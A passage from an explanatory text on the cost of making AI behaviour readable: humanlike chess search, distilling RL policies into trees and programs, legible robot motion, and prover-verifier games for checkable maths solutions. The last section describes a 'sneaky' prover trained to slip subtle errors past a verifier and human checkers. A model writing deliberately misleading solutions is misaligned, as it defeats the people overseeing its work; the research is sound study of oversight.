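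Matching human moves is also different from matching human strength. Zhang and colleagues had several programs play 7,483 fast games on Lichess against 2,412 people. From the results they calculated how strong each program was against weak and strong opponents:

| Program | Rating against 1100-rated players | Rating against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|
| Maia | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, without search | 1134 | 2136 |
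| Allie, always playing its likeliest 2500-level move | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie, same amount of search every move | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, more search where people think longer | 1196 | 2528 |

Without search, Allie was about as strong as the weaker players but more than 350 rating points weaker than the 2500-rated ones. Strong players calculate ahead, and a network that picks a move in one pass tends to blunder pieces in ways they don't. With search, Allie was about as strong as the 2500-rated players too, and it matched human moves slightly more often.

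### Search that stays close to human play

Allie's search follows an idea that Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) set out in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. The program chooses the policy π (a probability for each move) that maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

The first sum is the expected value of the program's move. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far π is from the imitation policy τ. When the values *Q* are fixed, the solution is

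$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

When λ is very large, the exponential is nearly the same for every move, so the program simply imitates people. As λ approaches zero, the program plays the move with the highest value, however rarely people choose it. The exception is a move with an imitation probability of exactly zero, which the program never plays at any positive λ.

In an invented position with three possible moves, people play A 70% of the time, B 28% and C 2%. The search gives expected scores of 0.50 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.65 for C.

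| λ | A | B | C | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (imitation) | 70% | 28% | 2% | 0.517 |
| 0.1 | 56% | 37% | 7% | 0.529 |
| 0.05 | 38% | 41% | 22% | 0.553 |
| 0.03 | 14% | 29% | 58% | 0.601 |
| Near 0 (best move) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.650 |

At λ = 0.05, the most likely move is B, which is better than A and still common among people. The program loses 0.097 points per move compared with always playing C.

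In chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues used the search formula above with τ from human games. For a fixed number of tries, its constant *c* does the same job as λ. They combined the 1900-level Maia with a light search of 50 tries per move, and tested how well it predicted human moves and how it did in 1,000 games against Maia alone. The last column converts the scores with the Elo formula:

| *c* | Human moves matched | Score against Maia alone | Elo lead |
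|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2% | 50% | 0 |
| 10 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 166 |
| 5 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 235 |
| 2 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 346 |
| 1 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 429 |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 491 |

As *c* was lowered to 1, the program became stronger and still matched human moves better than Maia alone did. Gains in strength reduced the match only below *c* = 2, where the search started to find moves that players at this level would miss. In Go, the best setting raised the match from 57.8% to 58.5% and scored 87.6% against the imitation model alone.

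McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had found that adding search lowered Maia's rate of matching human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points. Jacob and colleagues, who found that search raised the rate, attribute the difference to the search settings, since the earlier test used those of a standard engine. Their gains tended to be larger in slow games, where people have more time to calculate.

### The loss against an unconstrained engine

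The 346-point lead shows how much strength a little search adds to a weak imitation policy. Measuring the capability cost requires a comparison with the best engine that isn't restricted to humanlike moves.

Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues came closer to a direct measurement in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024). They combined search with the weakest Maia, which imitates 1100-rated players, and had the result play a small version of Leela. It scored 0.5%, a deficit of about 920 points by the Elo formula. The margin of error is as large as the score, so the true deficit could be much larger or somewhat smaller. A program that imitates masters would have a smaller deficit. Even so, a humanlike program can gain a few hundred points over pure imitation and still have almost no chance against an engine.

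Monroe and colleagues conclude that human compatibility and performance need not be opposing goals. Their network design produced Maia-3, the most accurate model of human moves, and also added more than 100 Elo points to Leela. But Maia-3 and Leela's network are separate, with the first trained on human games and the second on Leela's own games. The result therefore shows that one design suits both goals, but it doesn't show that one program can achieve both at once.

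### Games with partners

An unexpected move is often an advantage in chess, but in a game with partners, a player may lose the benefit of a move that their partner doesn't expect. Jacob and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which has to follow human drivers' convention even if it has worked out a different one with copies of itself. Restricting a program to humanlike moves can therefore make it better at games with partners.

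Diplomacy is a mixed case. Seven players compete for control of a map of Europe and reveal their orders simultaneously. One player's army can support another's attack, and few players win without this help. Jacob and colleagues tested a program on the version without conversation. It took up to 30 likely actions for each player from an imitation policy, then looked for an equilibrium in which the λ penalty for departing from human play applied to every player. The program played against six copies of the imitation policy, so an equally good player would average 14.3%.

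| λ | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.1% |
| 0.01 | 44.2% |
| 0.001 | 52.7% |
| 0.0001 | 49.7% |
| 0 (no penalty) | 46.5% |

In this test, a program with a strict penalty (λ = 0.1) predicted human orders about as well as imitation did and scored more than 1.4 times as much. But its score was less than half that of search without the penalty. A mild penalty (λ = 0.001) raised the score by 6.2 points and made the program about 6 points better at predicting people.

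The gain at λ = 0.001 is less certain than it looks, because that setting was the best of several compared on the same test. In games among a mixed group of eight programs, the lead over a similar search without the penalty was only 1.6 points, which could be chance. The baseline was also partly humanlike, since even at λ = 0 the program chose among actions from the imitation policy. The penalty applied to both the program's own moves and its model of the other players, so better predictions of the other players might explain the whole gain. In that case, a program could keep the humanlike model of its opponents without restricting its own moves.

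Meta's later Diplomacy agents, Diplodocus and Cicero, also used search anchored to human play. Cicero played the version that allows conversation and negotiated in English, so its plans had to make sense to allies who could refuse them.

Hanabi is a cooperative card game. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and they give a limited number of hints to help each other play the cards in the right order, for a maximum score of 25. Success depends heavily on conventions about what a hint means. Jacob and colleagues trained an imitation policy on about 236,000 human games, then added search. The scores below are for two copies of the program playing together, each always choosing its most likely move. λ is measured in the game's points, so its values can't be compared with those for Diplomacy.

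| λ | Human moves predicted | Score out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 63.6% | 19.7 |
| 10 | About the same | 22.0 |
| 2 | 62.4% | 22.9 |
| 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.7 |
| 0 (no penalty) | 25.3% | 20.0 |

Search without a penalty did little better than imitation and predicted people poorly. This was partly because the program guessed its own cards with a network trained on humanlike games, and those guesses probably got worse as play moved away from human habits. When only one player searched and the possible cards were worked out exactly, unpenalised search scored 23.5. The setting that matches imitation at predicting people scores 1.5 points below that stronger baseline, and the best setting scores only 0.2 above it. All the partners were programs, so these scores don't show how well a person would do when playing with one.

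### Chess with a weak partner

Hamade and colleagues had teams of two engines play chess. Each team paired a strong engine with a weak one, the Maia model that imitates 1100-rated players. In one variant, a coin flip before each move decided which engine played it, and the two could not consult each other. In the other, called hand and brain, the strong engine named a type of piece and Maia chose a move for a piece of that type.

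One program, the expector, looks two moves ahead (one by each side) and considers the four ways the coin could fall. It uses models of the other players to predict their moves and picks the move with the best average chance of winning. Playing alone against Leela, the expector scored 14.0%, a deficit of about 315 Elo points. In the coin-flip game, the expector and its Maia scored 66.5% against Leela and an identical Maia, a lead of about 119 points. In hand and brain, the best result was about 60%, from the combination of Maia and search that had scored 0.5% playing alone against Leela.

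The expector's team had the advantage because the expector's partner played better than Leela's. The expector's own moves lost an average of 1.37 percentage points in winning chances, slightly more than Leela's 1.16, but its partner's moves lost only 3.37, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner. This 0.84-point difference between the partners came partly from the expector helping its own Maia and partly from it creating difficult positions for the other team's Maia.

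Hamade and colleagues also tried a second Maia in the strong engine's place, to check whether just any weaker engine would work better with Maia. It did not beat Leela's team. The expector did have the advantage of an exact model of its partner, which it would not have with a real person. For a buyer who wants an engine to work alongside employees, the result is a reason to test the whole team, since Leela would have ranked first among the engines playing alone.

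### Humanlike moves and understanding

Hamade and colleagues propose counting a move as interpretable only if a weaker player can follow it up effectively. This is different from requiring moves to resemble human play. Maia predicts blunders better than Leela does, but a person may learn nothing from a blunder except that people make it. A move typical of masters may also mean nothing to a beginner.

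The best players' moves are also hard for imitation networks to predict. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) added Stockfish's evaluations to a smaller version of Maia-3. In fast Lichess games by players rated above 3000, this raised how often the model matched the human's move from 60.1% to 66.1%. Experiments with and without the evaluations suggest that nearly all of the gain came from search. The gain was largest where Maia-3's first choice had a tactical flaw that the human avoided. Humans played these moves, but a club player might not manage the calculation behind them. In Go, search helped predict the moves of professionals but not those of amateurs.

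The restriction can also exclude moves that people would understand. For example, an engine might give up its queen to force checkmate in three moves. Few club players would consider the sacrifice, so a policy trained to imitate them would give it a low probability. Yet anyone who sees the three moves played out can check that every reply loses. Showing players the line afterwards would let them learn from the engine while preserving its full strength.

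The results above measure whether a program chose the same move as a person, and who won, but none of them test comprehension. Zhang and colleagues surveyed players after their games, and some praised Allie for making human mistakes, but the players knew they were facing a program. A better test would show people a move and have them choose the next one, or include some bad moves for them to identify.

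### As engines pull away

The engines are still improving. Monroe and colleagues cite tests in which Stockfish gained about 46 Elo points in 14 months. Leela, with the new network design, then beat Stockfish in several tournaments. If human play did not improve, engine gains at Stockfish's pace would widen the gap between engines and humanlike play by about 40 Elo points a year.

The current gap is harder to measure because engines and people are mostly rated against different opponents. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) note in *Beyond Search-Imitation* that one chess network was rated 2895 against people in fast games on Lichess but 2299 in a tournament of engines. Subtracting a human rating from an engine's could therefore misstate the gap by hundreds of points.

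The trend also looks different when measured by expected score instead of Elo. By the Elo formula, a program rated 800 points below its opponent has an expected score of 1%, and one rated 1,200 points below has 0.1%. Once the gap reaches 800 points, further progress by the engines lowers the humanlike program's expected score by less than one point in 100 games, even though the Elo gap keeps growing. For someone who uses the engine to analyse positions, the more useful measure is how much worse each humanlike move is than the engine's best move.

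That loss can grow even if people's play doesn't change. In the three-move example, suppose a stronger engine shows that C is worth 0.80 instead of 0.65. With λ still at 0.05, the program would play C 85% of the time instead of 22% and would no longer be very humanlike. To bring C back to 22%, the developer would have to raise λ to about 0.11. The program would then lose 0.22 of a point compared with the best move, more than twice as much as before.

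How much playing strength a program loses also depends on whose moves it must resemble. Stockfish matched 1900-rated players more often than 1100-rated ones, so a program that imitates stronger players should lose less. But there is little clean data on the very best players. Carlson found that 76–98% of the positions in the raw Lichess data for ratings above 3000 came from declared engine accounts or accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules. A developer who trained on those games without filtering them would partly be imitating engines, and would underestimate the loss in strength.

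## Control policies and robot motions people can follow

A controller for a car or a robot acts many times a second, and each action changes the situation it faces next. Its policy is the rule that turns its current sensor readings into an action. A thermostat, for example, has a policy anyone can understand, which is to turn the heating on below 19°C.

Deep reinforcement learning produces a policy in the form of a neural network. Training runs the network in a simulator and adjusts its parameters to raise the return, which is the total reward over one game or race. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) describes a network trained for simulated racing that had three layers of 600 units each, plus some smaller ones. Nobody can follow that many parameters by hand. The network's actions are also hard to interpret because the benefit of an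 action may come only much later. Someone who sees the network brake can't tell whether it is preparing for a corner or repeating a habit it picked up by chance in training.

### Copying a network into a decision tree

The imitation policies in chess copy people. VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, developed, copies a trained network into a decision tree:

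1. Run the network in the simulator and record each state (the readings at one moment) with the action the network chose.
2. Fit a tree to these records.
3. Run the tree, and record what the network would have done in each state the tree reaches.
4. Add the new records, fit another tree and repeat. At the end, keep the tree that performs best.

The third step is necessary because the tree makes mistakes that the network doesn't, and these lead to states that never occur in the network's own games.

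A small tree can't copy every action, so VIPER concentrates on the states where a wrong action does the most damage. It samples each state *s* for training in proportion to

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where *V*(*s*) is the return the network would earn from that state onwards, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the return if action *a* comes first and the network then takes over. Take cart-pole, in which the controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it, with invented numbers. If the pole is upright, the network can correct a wrong push, so *V* might be 200 and the worst *Q* 199, for a weight of 1. If the pole is about to fall, *V* might be 150 and the worst *Q* 10, for a weight of 140.

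Ranking policies by how often their actions match those of the best policy can put a worse policy above a better one. Bastani and colleagues construct a problem in which a policy that agrees with the best one in every state but one earns nothing, while a policy that disagrees almost everywhere earns nearly the maximum. In the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes (questions and end points) for a perfect score, while the same procedure without the weights needed 7,967.

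| Task | Tree size | Tree's return | Network's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 3 nodes | 200 | 200 |
| Toy version of Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated runner) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three tasks have a maximum score that both policies reach, so they can't show whether the network would do better on a harder task. Half-cheetah has no maximum score, and there the tree scores 4% lower than the network despite having almost 10,000 nodes.

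Large trees are also barely readable. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that deep VIPER trees fail Lipton's test of simulatability, because people can't do the computations themselves. Smaller trees would be easier to read, but they can play much worse. In Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21, a tree with 127 nodes scored 20 and one with 31 nodes scored 0.

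Bastani and colleagues wanted decision trees mainly because software can prove how they will behave. Their tree for toy Pong had played perfectly in 50 test games, but the software found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle could miss the ball. They added one question at the top of the tree, and the software then proved in under five seconds that the new tree never loses.

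### Searching for a short program

Verma and colleagues looked for a program instead of a tree. They first specified its general shape, a set of if-statements that switch between standard engineering controllers. Their algorithm then tried short programs of that shape and tuned the constants until the program's actions were close to those of a trained network. This is the steering program it found for a track called Aalborg:

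$$\text{steering} = 0.97\,e_t + 0.05\sum_{i=0}^{4} e_{t-i} + 49.98\,(e_t - e_{t-1})$$

Here *e*ₜ is how far the car must move sideways to return to the centre of the track. The three terms respond to the current error, the total of the last five errors and the latest change in the error. A second program controls acceleration, aiming for one engine speed when the car is almost exactly in the centre and a slightly lower one otherwise. The two programs use only two of the car's 29 sensors.

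The programs were slower than the network. On an easy track, a lap took 61.6 seconds instead of 54.3 (13% longer), and on Aalborg it took 158.9 seconds instead of 109.7 (45% longer). The losses were smaller when measured by the reward used in training, at 3% and 23%. The search also depended on human knowledge, since without the specified shape it found no program within its twelve-hour limit that could finish the race.

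On simple control tasks, some of the performance loss occurred because the search method missed readable policies that could do the job. On cart-pole, the best program Verma and colleagues found scored 183, compared with 198 for their neural network. VIPER's three-node decision tree scored a perfect 200 on a slightly different version of the task.

### Tracks and levels not seen in training

When Verma and colleagues moved both drivers to four new tracks, the network crashed on all of them and the programs finished. This looks like a benefit large enough to make up for slower laps. But Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs finished because they drove slowly. They trained new networks with the reward

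$$\beta V\cos\theta - |V\sin\theta| - V|d|$$

where *V* is the car's speed, θ its angle to the track and *d* its distance from the centre. Lowering β from 1 to 0.5 halves the reward for forward speed.

| Track | Program | Original network | Cautious network | Cautious networks that finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy track (training) | 1:02 | 0:54 | 1:17 | 13 of 30 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:41 | Crashed | 1:48 | 10 of 13 |
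| E-Road | 1:52 | Crashed | 1:54 | 9 of 13 |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:39 | 1:50 | 2:24 | 4 of 15 |
| Alpine 2 | 3:17 | Crashed | 3:13 | 4 of 4 |
| Ruudskogen | 3:20 | Crashed | 2:46 | 4 of 4 |

Most of the cautious networks that learned their training track also finished the new ones. Those trained on Aalborg were faster than the programs on every track, but those trained on the easy track were always slower. The programs' remaining advantage is reliability, since most of the cautious networks never learned to complete a lap. A developer who can train 15 networks and discard 11 doesn't need a program to cope with new tracks.

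Rajabpour and colleagues found something similar in Karel, a set of grid puzzles. Earlier networks had solved small grids but mostly failed on grids of 100 by 100 cells, where programs did better. Those networks had either seen the whole grid or used a complicated form of memory. Rajabpour and colleagues used a simple network that, like the programs, saw only the neighbouring cells, but also saw its own last action. It got full marks on four of the five puzzles at the larger size, compared with two for the programs.

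A program does have an advantage when the task needs an algorithm that networks struggle to learn. For mazes with few walls, a language model wrote a program that searches outwards from the start and records where it has been. It solved every test maze, including ones 25 times as large as those in training, while the networks averaged about 0.1 out of 1 at either size. This was a single run, and the program relied on jumping between distant cells, which a real robot can't do. In most of these comparisons, the program's better performance in new places was a reason to train the network differently, and it offsets little of the program's loss.

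### Games played from pixels

All the readable policies so far used inputs that already meant something to people, such as the position of a ball. VIPER's Pong tree used seven such numbers, which Bastani and colleagues extracted from the screen, while the network it copied took the screen images as input. A tree that split on single pixels would be as meaningless to people as a point score over pixels.

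*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) puts a layer of named concepts between the screen and the policy, much like the concept layers in image classifiers. The policy takes objects and their relations as input, and VIPER then converts the policy into a decision tree. On nine Atari games, these agents scored about as well as or better than networks trained on pixels. The baseline was somewhat weak, since the pixel networks scored slightly lower than earlier published ones.

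As in the image classifiers, the step from pixels to concepts is often still a black box. Readable inputs also don't guarantee a sensible policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tested object-based agents on simplified versions of Atari games. Representing the game as objects helped mainly when its appearance changed, and much less when its rules of motion changed.

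### Trees trained directly

A tree trained to copy a network is limited to a policy that may be impossible to express in a few questions. Training the tree directly on the task could find a policy better suited to a small tree, but *SPOT* (2025) explains why this is hard. As with the word selectors in text classifiers, the usual method of training by small adjustments doesn't work, because a tree's output jumps when a threshold moves past a data point. A developer also can't fit the tree to a fixed set of examples, because changing the tree changes which states it will reach.

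*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) presents SYMPOL, a method that adapts the usual training procedure to work on trees. Some earlier methods trained a softer model and then converted it into a tree, which reduced performance. SYMPOL avoids this loss by training the final tree throughout. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), a thesis that includes this work, describes the resulting policies as compact. A small tree still can't express everything a network can.

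It is also unclear in advance whether a tree is the right form. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025), Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues copied expert networks into several kinds of small program and found that no kind gave the best balance of performance and interpretability on every task. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) builds on their method by cutting branches from the copied trees.

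### Policies that language models write

Language models can now write a policy as ordinary code, so the policy needs neither a neural network nor a hand-made programming language. In *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025), a language model writes candidate programs, views images of their behavior and revises the best ones. The resulting programs performed comparably to PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on two control tasks. *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) compares three search strategies of this kind on a simulated moon landing.

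Weng (2026), in *Learning Beyond Gradients*, let a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 write policies, watch replays of their failures and edit the code. In Breakout, the first good version stopped scoring at 387 because the ball kept following the same path without hitting new bricks. The agent added a rule that shifts the paddle slightly after a long time without points, and after further fixes the program reached the maximum score of 864. It later also reached 864 from the screen image, finding the ball and paddle by their colours.

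Weng then ran the same process on 57 Atari games without human help. The scores are medians across the games, with 1 being a human player's level. Working from images, the programs reached 0.81 after about 10 million steps of play, compared with 0.88 and 0.92 for two versions of PPO. Weng also reports 0.83 for the programs and 0.80 and 0.98 for PPO, but those scores use the better of two kinds of input for each game, one of which reads the game's memory directly. The image-only loss of roughly 0.1 is the fairer estimate, but it is measured only against PPO, which is far from the strongest method on these games, and it leaves out the computing that the coding agent used.

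Results differed widely between games, which the median doesn't show. PPO was much stronger on several, including Atlantis and Video Pinball. In Montezuma's Revenge, which requires long-term planning, the best program scored 400 points by replaying a fixed sequence of 86 manoeuvres that would be useless if anything changed.

A robot's control code can be easy to read even when the robot's actions are hard to predict. Weng's program for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, starts with a rhythmic gait that scored 3,162 on its own. At every step, the program tries dozens of small corrections in a simulation and applies the best one. This raised the average score to about 6,000, which is in the usual range for deep reinforcement learning. An engineer can understand the procedure but can't work out the next action by hand, and the program needs an accurate model of the robot while it runs. If people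 must be able to follow each action, the fair comparison is the gait alone, which scores roughly half as much as the full program.

A similar program scored 11,837 on half-cheetah, nearly three times as much as the 2018 network that VIPER copied. The versions of the task may differ, but that network was probably a weak baseline, so VIPER's 4% loss is likely an underestimate.

### Motion that shows its goal

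People who work beside a robot usually need to know its immediate goal, such as which cup it is reaching for, and don't need to read its policy. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) separate two properties that engineers had tended to treat as one. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. This meaning of legibility is narrower than the ability to spot errors.

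Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give the mathematics. They assume that people expect a robot to move efficiently, which means minimising some cost, such as the length of the path. The most predictable path is then the cheapest one. An observer who has seen the path up to a point *Q* gives each possible goal *G* the probability

$$P(G \mid \text{path so far}) \propto P(G)\,e^{\,V_G(S)-V_G(Q)}$$

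where *P*(*G*) is the probability before the robot moves, *S* is the starting point and *V*_G is the lowest cost of reaching *G* from a given point. A goal becomes more likely the more progress the robot has made towards it. The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal *G*\* over the whole motion of duration *T*, with more weight on the early part:

$$\text{legibility} = \frac{\int_0^T P(G^*\mid \text{path up to } t)\,(T-t)\,dt}{\int_0^T (T-t)\,dt}$$

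Suppose a robot's hand starts 10 cm from each of two cups that are 4 cm apart, and the cost of a path is its length in centimetres. If the hand moves 2 cm straight towards the right-hand cup, it is 8.0 cm from that cup and 8.2 cm from the other, and the observer gives the right-hand cup a probability of only 55%. If the hand instead swings out to the right for 2 cm, it is 8.5 cm from the right-hand cup and 9.2 cm from the other, and the probability rises to 67%, but the whole path is now at least 10.5 cm long instead of 10. The straight path is the shortest, so any path that reveals the goal sooner has to be longer.

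The extra length depends on the scene. The robot has to exaggerate its path more when objects are close together. If the target is the middle of three objects, legibility adds no length. The straight path is then the most legible, because bending either way would suggest that the robot is heading for a neighbouring object.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested predictable and legible motion on 432 people recruited online, who watched videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human arm. Some rated how well the motion matched their expectations, and they rated predictable paths 0.8 points higher than legible ones on a seven-point scale. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal, and scored higher for earlier correct answers. They averaged 6.75 for legible paths and 5.73 for predictable ones, while random guessing would have scored 2.5. Both effects were small,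 with the type of path explaining about 2% of the variation.

HERB's predictable path didn't match people's expectations better. When the researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach for the object, each described a different motion. One expected it to move one joint at a time, and another thought it would push against the other object. A robot can't calculate which path will look efficient to observers who disagree about what efficient means.

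The legibility score has no built-in limit on exaggeration, so with two goals a planner can keep raising the score by swinging further from the wrong one. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) therefore sets a maximum path cost, β. In tests with 297 people, legibility rose until β reached 40 and then levelled off, with no significant fall even at 320. But most people answered early in the most exaggerated motion, so the test provided little evidence about the rest of it. The researchers then showed 90 people the first half of each motion. These viewers were less confident about the goal at 320 than at 40, and more of them believed the robot was heading for neither object.

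These viewers only watched, so the studies can't show whether a longer path is worth the time. In *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015), people worked with a robot on a physical task, and predictable and legible motion improved the team's performance and people's trust and comfort. A longer reach can save time overall when someone is waiting to see which object the robot will take. If it adds 0.2 seconds but reveals the goal half a second sooner, the person can start earlier and the pair may finish faster.

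## Written solutions trained to be easy to check

A written solution to a maths problem is in words and numbers, so anyone who knows the subject can read each line. But finding any mistake in the time available takes effort. Language models can write solutions that make mistakes easier or harder to find, depending on what their developers reward in training.

### Training for the right answer alone

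In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school word problems. The model had already learned from human-written derivations, and people could follow its solutions. In the baseline experiment, reinforcement learning rewarded a solution only if its final answer was right. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it began to solve each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, even when the answer was correct.

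To measure the effect on readers, the researchers had 75 contractors judge whether solutions from several models were correct, collecting 15,983 judgments. The contractors had 45 seconds per solution and no calculator or scratch paper. Each saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, so guessing would have scored 50%. They judged the starting model's solutions reliably but were slower and less accurate on solutions from the model trained for correctness alone. They made nearly twice as many errors on those, according to OpenAI's summary of the research, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

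The decline was greatest on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where a reader most needs to catch mistakes. The way the researchers chose problems may explain some of the decline. They kept only those for which they had both right and wrong solutions, and for a more accurate model these are likely to be harder. They also counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right, so a contractor who rejected muddled reasoning with a right answer would have been marked wrong.

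### A game between two models

Kirchner and colleagues then tried to keep the solutions legible by training the model, which they call the prover, against a much smaller model, the verifier. The verifier *v* reads a problem *x* and a solution, and estimates whether the solution is correct. The aim is a helpful prover *h* and a verifier with two properties:

$$\textbf{Completeness: } \text{for every } x,\; h(x) \text{ is correct and } v(x, h(x)) = 1$$

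$$\textbf{Soundness: } \text{for every } x \text{ and every prover } \pi',\; \text{if } \pi'(x) \text{ is incorrect, then } v(x, \pi'(x)) = 0$$

Here π′ can be any prover of the same kind as *h*, including one trained to deceive. Both properties are necessary because a verifier could be sound by rejecting everything, or complete by accepting everything if the prover was always right. Neural networks can only approximate these properties.

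Training alternates between the two models:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones for the same problem.
2. The prover learns by reinforcement learning, with a prompt that makes it either helpful or sneaky. In the helpful role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns them for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
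3. When the sneaky solutions convince the verifier as well as the helpful ones do, the round ends. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training data, return both models to their starting parameters and begin again.

One sneaky solution from a later round is about two flatmates who split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet. A gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The solution gives 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, which raises the paint needed from three gallons to four and each person's share from $75 to $100. Every other step is correct. Sneaky solutions from early rounds often had several obvious mistakes, and one about lemonade digressed into the seller's motives.

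The details of the reward matter for the accuracy lost. Let *V*′ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem. In the version that worked best, the reward was

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

A correct solution fits the helpful role, and an incorrect one fits the sneaky role. Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions to one problem, with these invented scores:

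| Solution | Verifier's score | *V*′ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, easy to check | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Wrong, looks easy to check | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Correct, hard to check | 1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Wrong, hard to check | 0 | −1.5 | −1 |

The clear correct solution does best, but the clear wrong one gets a better reward than the correct one that is hard to check.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, giving any solution that didn't fit its assigned role a fixed score lower than any of the verifier's. Training went worse, and they suspect this was because the helpful and sneaky solutions quickly developed different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without checking the maths. They didn't test this version on people, so its effect on legibility is unknown.

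### The accuracy lost

After the last round, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as the starting model's. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, read the results as showing that this prover solved about 60% of the problems, while the one trained only for correctness solved about 80%. By these figures, the legibility tax was about 20 percentage points, and the helpful prover made twice as many errors. According to OpenAI's summary, the helpful prover gained half as much accuracy as the prover trained only for correctness, which fits this reading if the starting model solved about 40% of the problems.

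Some of the 20 points probably come from the method. Kirchner and colleagues say their estimate may be too pessimistic because the prover had no scratch space. The same network was also trained both to be the helpful prover and to give wrong answers, which may be why the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round.

The experiment also doesn't show how much of the legibility required the game. Accuracy and legibility both changed gradually during correctness-only training, so stopping early would have given a less accurate but more readable model. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge this but know of no principled way to decide when to stop. If an early version had been 60% accurate and as easy to judge as the game-trained model, the game would not have improved the tradeoff between accuracy and legibility.

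The main human test covered only the helpful prover's mistakes, which nobody had designed to mislead. The finding that people also got worse at judging sneaky solutions comes from an earlier pilot with ten contractors. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results. It is therefore uncertain how well people can spot solutions designed to mislead them, even from a model trained in this way.

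### The size of the verifier

In the main experiment, the verifier had used about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in its original training. Training went much the same with verifiers up to about a sixtieth of the prover's compute, but it failed in different ways at the two extremes:

| Verifier's compute relative to the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | Unstable training and weak provers with poor legibility |
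| 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹·⁸ | Accuracy improved over the rounds |
| 1 (equal) | Strong provers with poor legibility, and a verifier that didn't become harder to fool |

When the prover was trained with the smallest verifier, one solution to a problem about a father's age was full of phrases about introducing useful notation and gave the answer as 385 dollars. A verifier this weak may be unable to check even a well-written solution, so the prover learns to produce whatever scores well. When the verifier is the same size as the prover, the sneaky prover may be able to predict the verifier's mistakes.

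These explanations are tentative. Kirchner and colleagues tuned the mixture of old and new solutions in the verifier's training data only for a verifier at 10⁻³, and they say poor settings could explain the failures at the extremes. The human evidence on the equal verifier also comes from the flawed pilot. A developer could reasonably start with a verifier in the middle range, but shouldn't treat the limits of that range as fixed.

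### A separate translator

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could find the answer and another could turn its working into a legible solution. Kim and Lee tried this. They trained a solver for correctness alone, then trained a translator to rewrite the solver's working, using a game in which a faithful translator defends the solver's answer and a sneaky one defends a wrong answer. Their definition of completeness does not require the answer always to be correct, only that the verifier accept the solution whenever the answer is correct.

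The solver and translator started from Llama-2-7b-chat, a model with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier had 1.5 billion. This is how they did on 1,024 grade-school problems, along with a prover that Kim and Lee trained by the older method:

| Model | Correct | Share of training gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.6% | 0% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% | 100% |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9% | Over 99% |
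| Older method, one prover | 22.3% | 27% |

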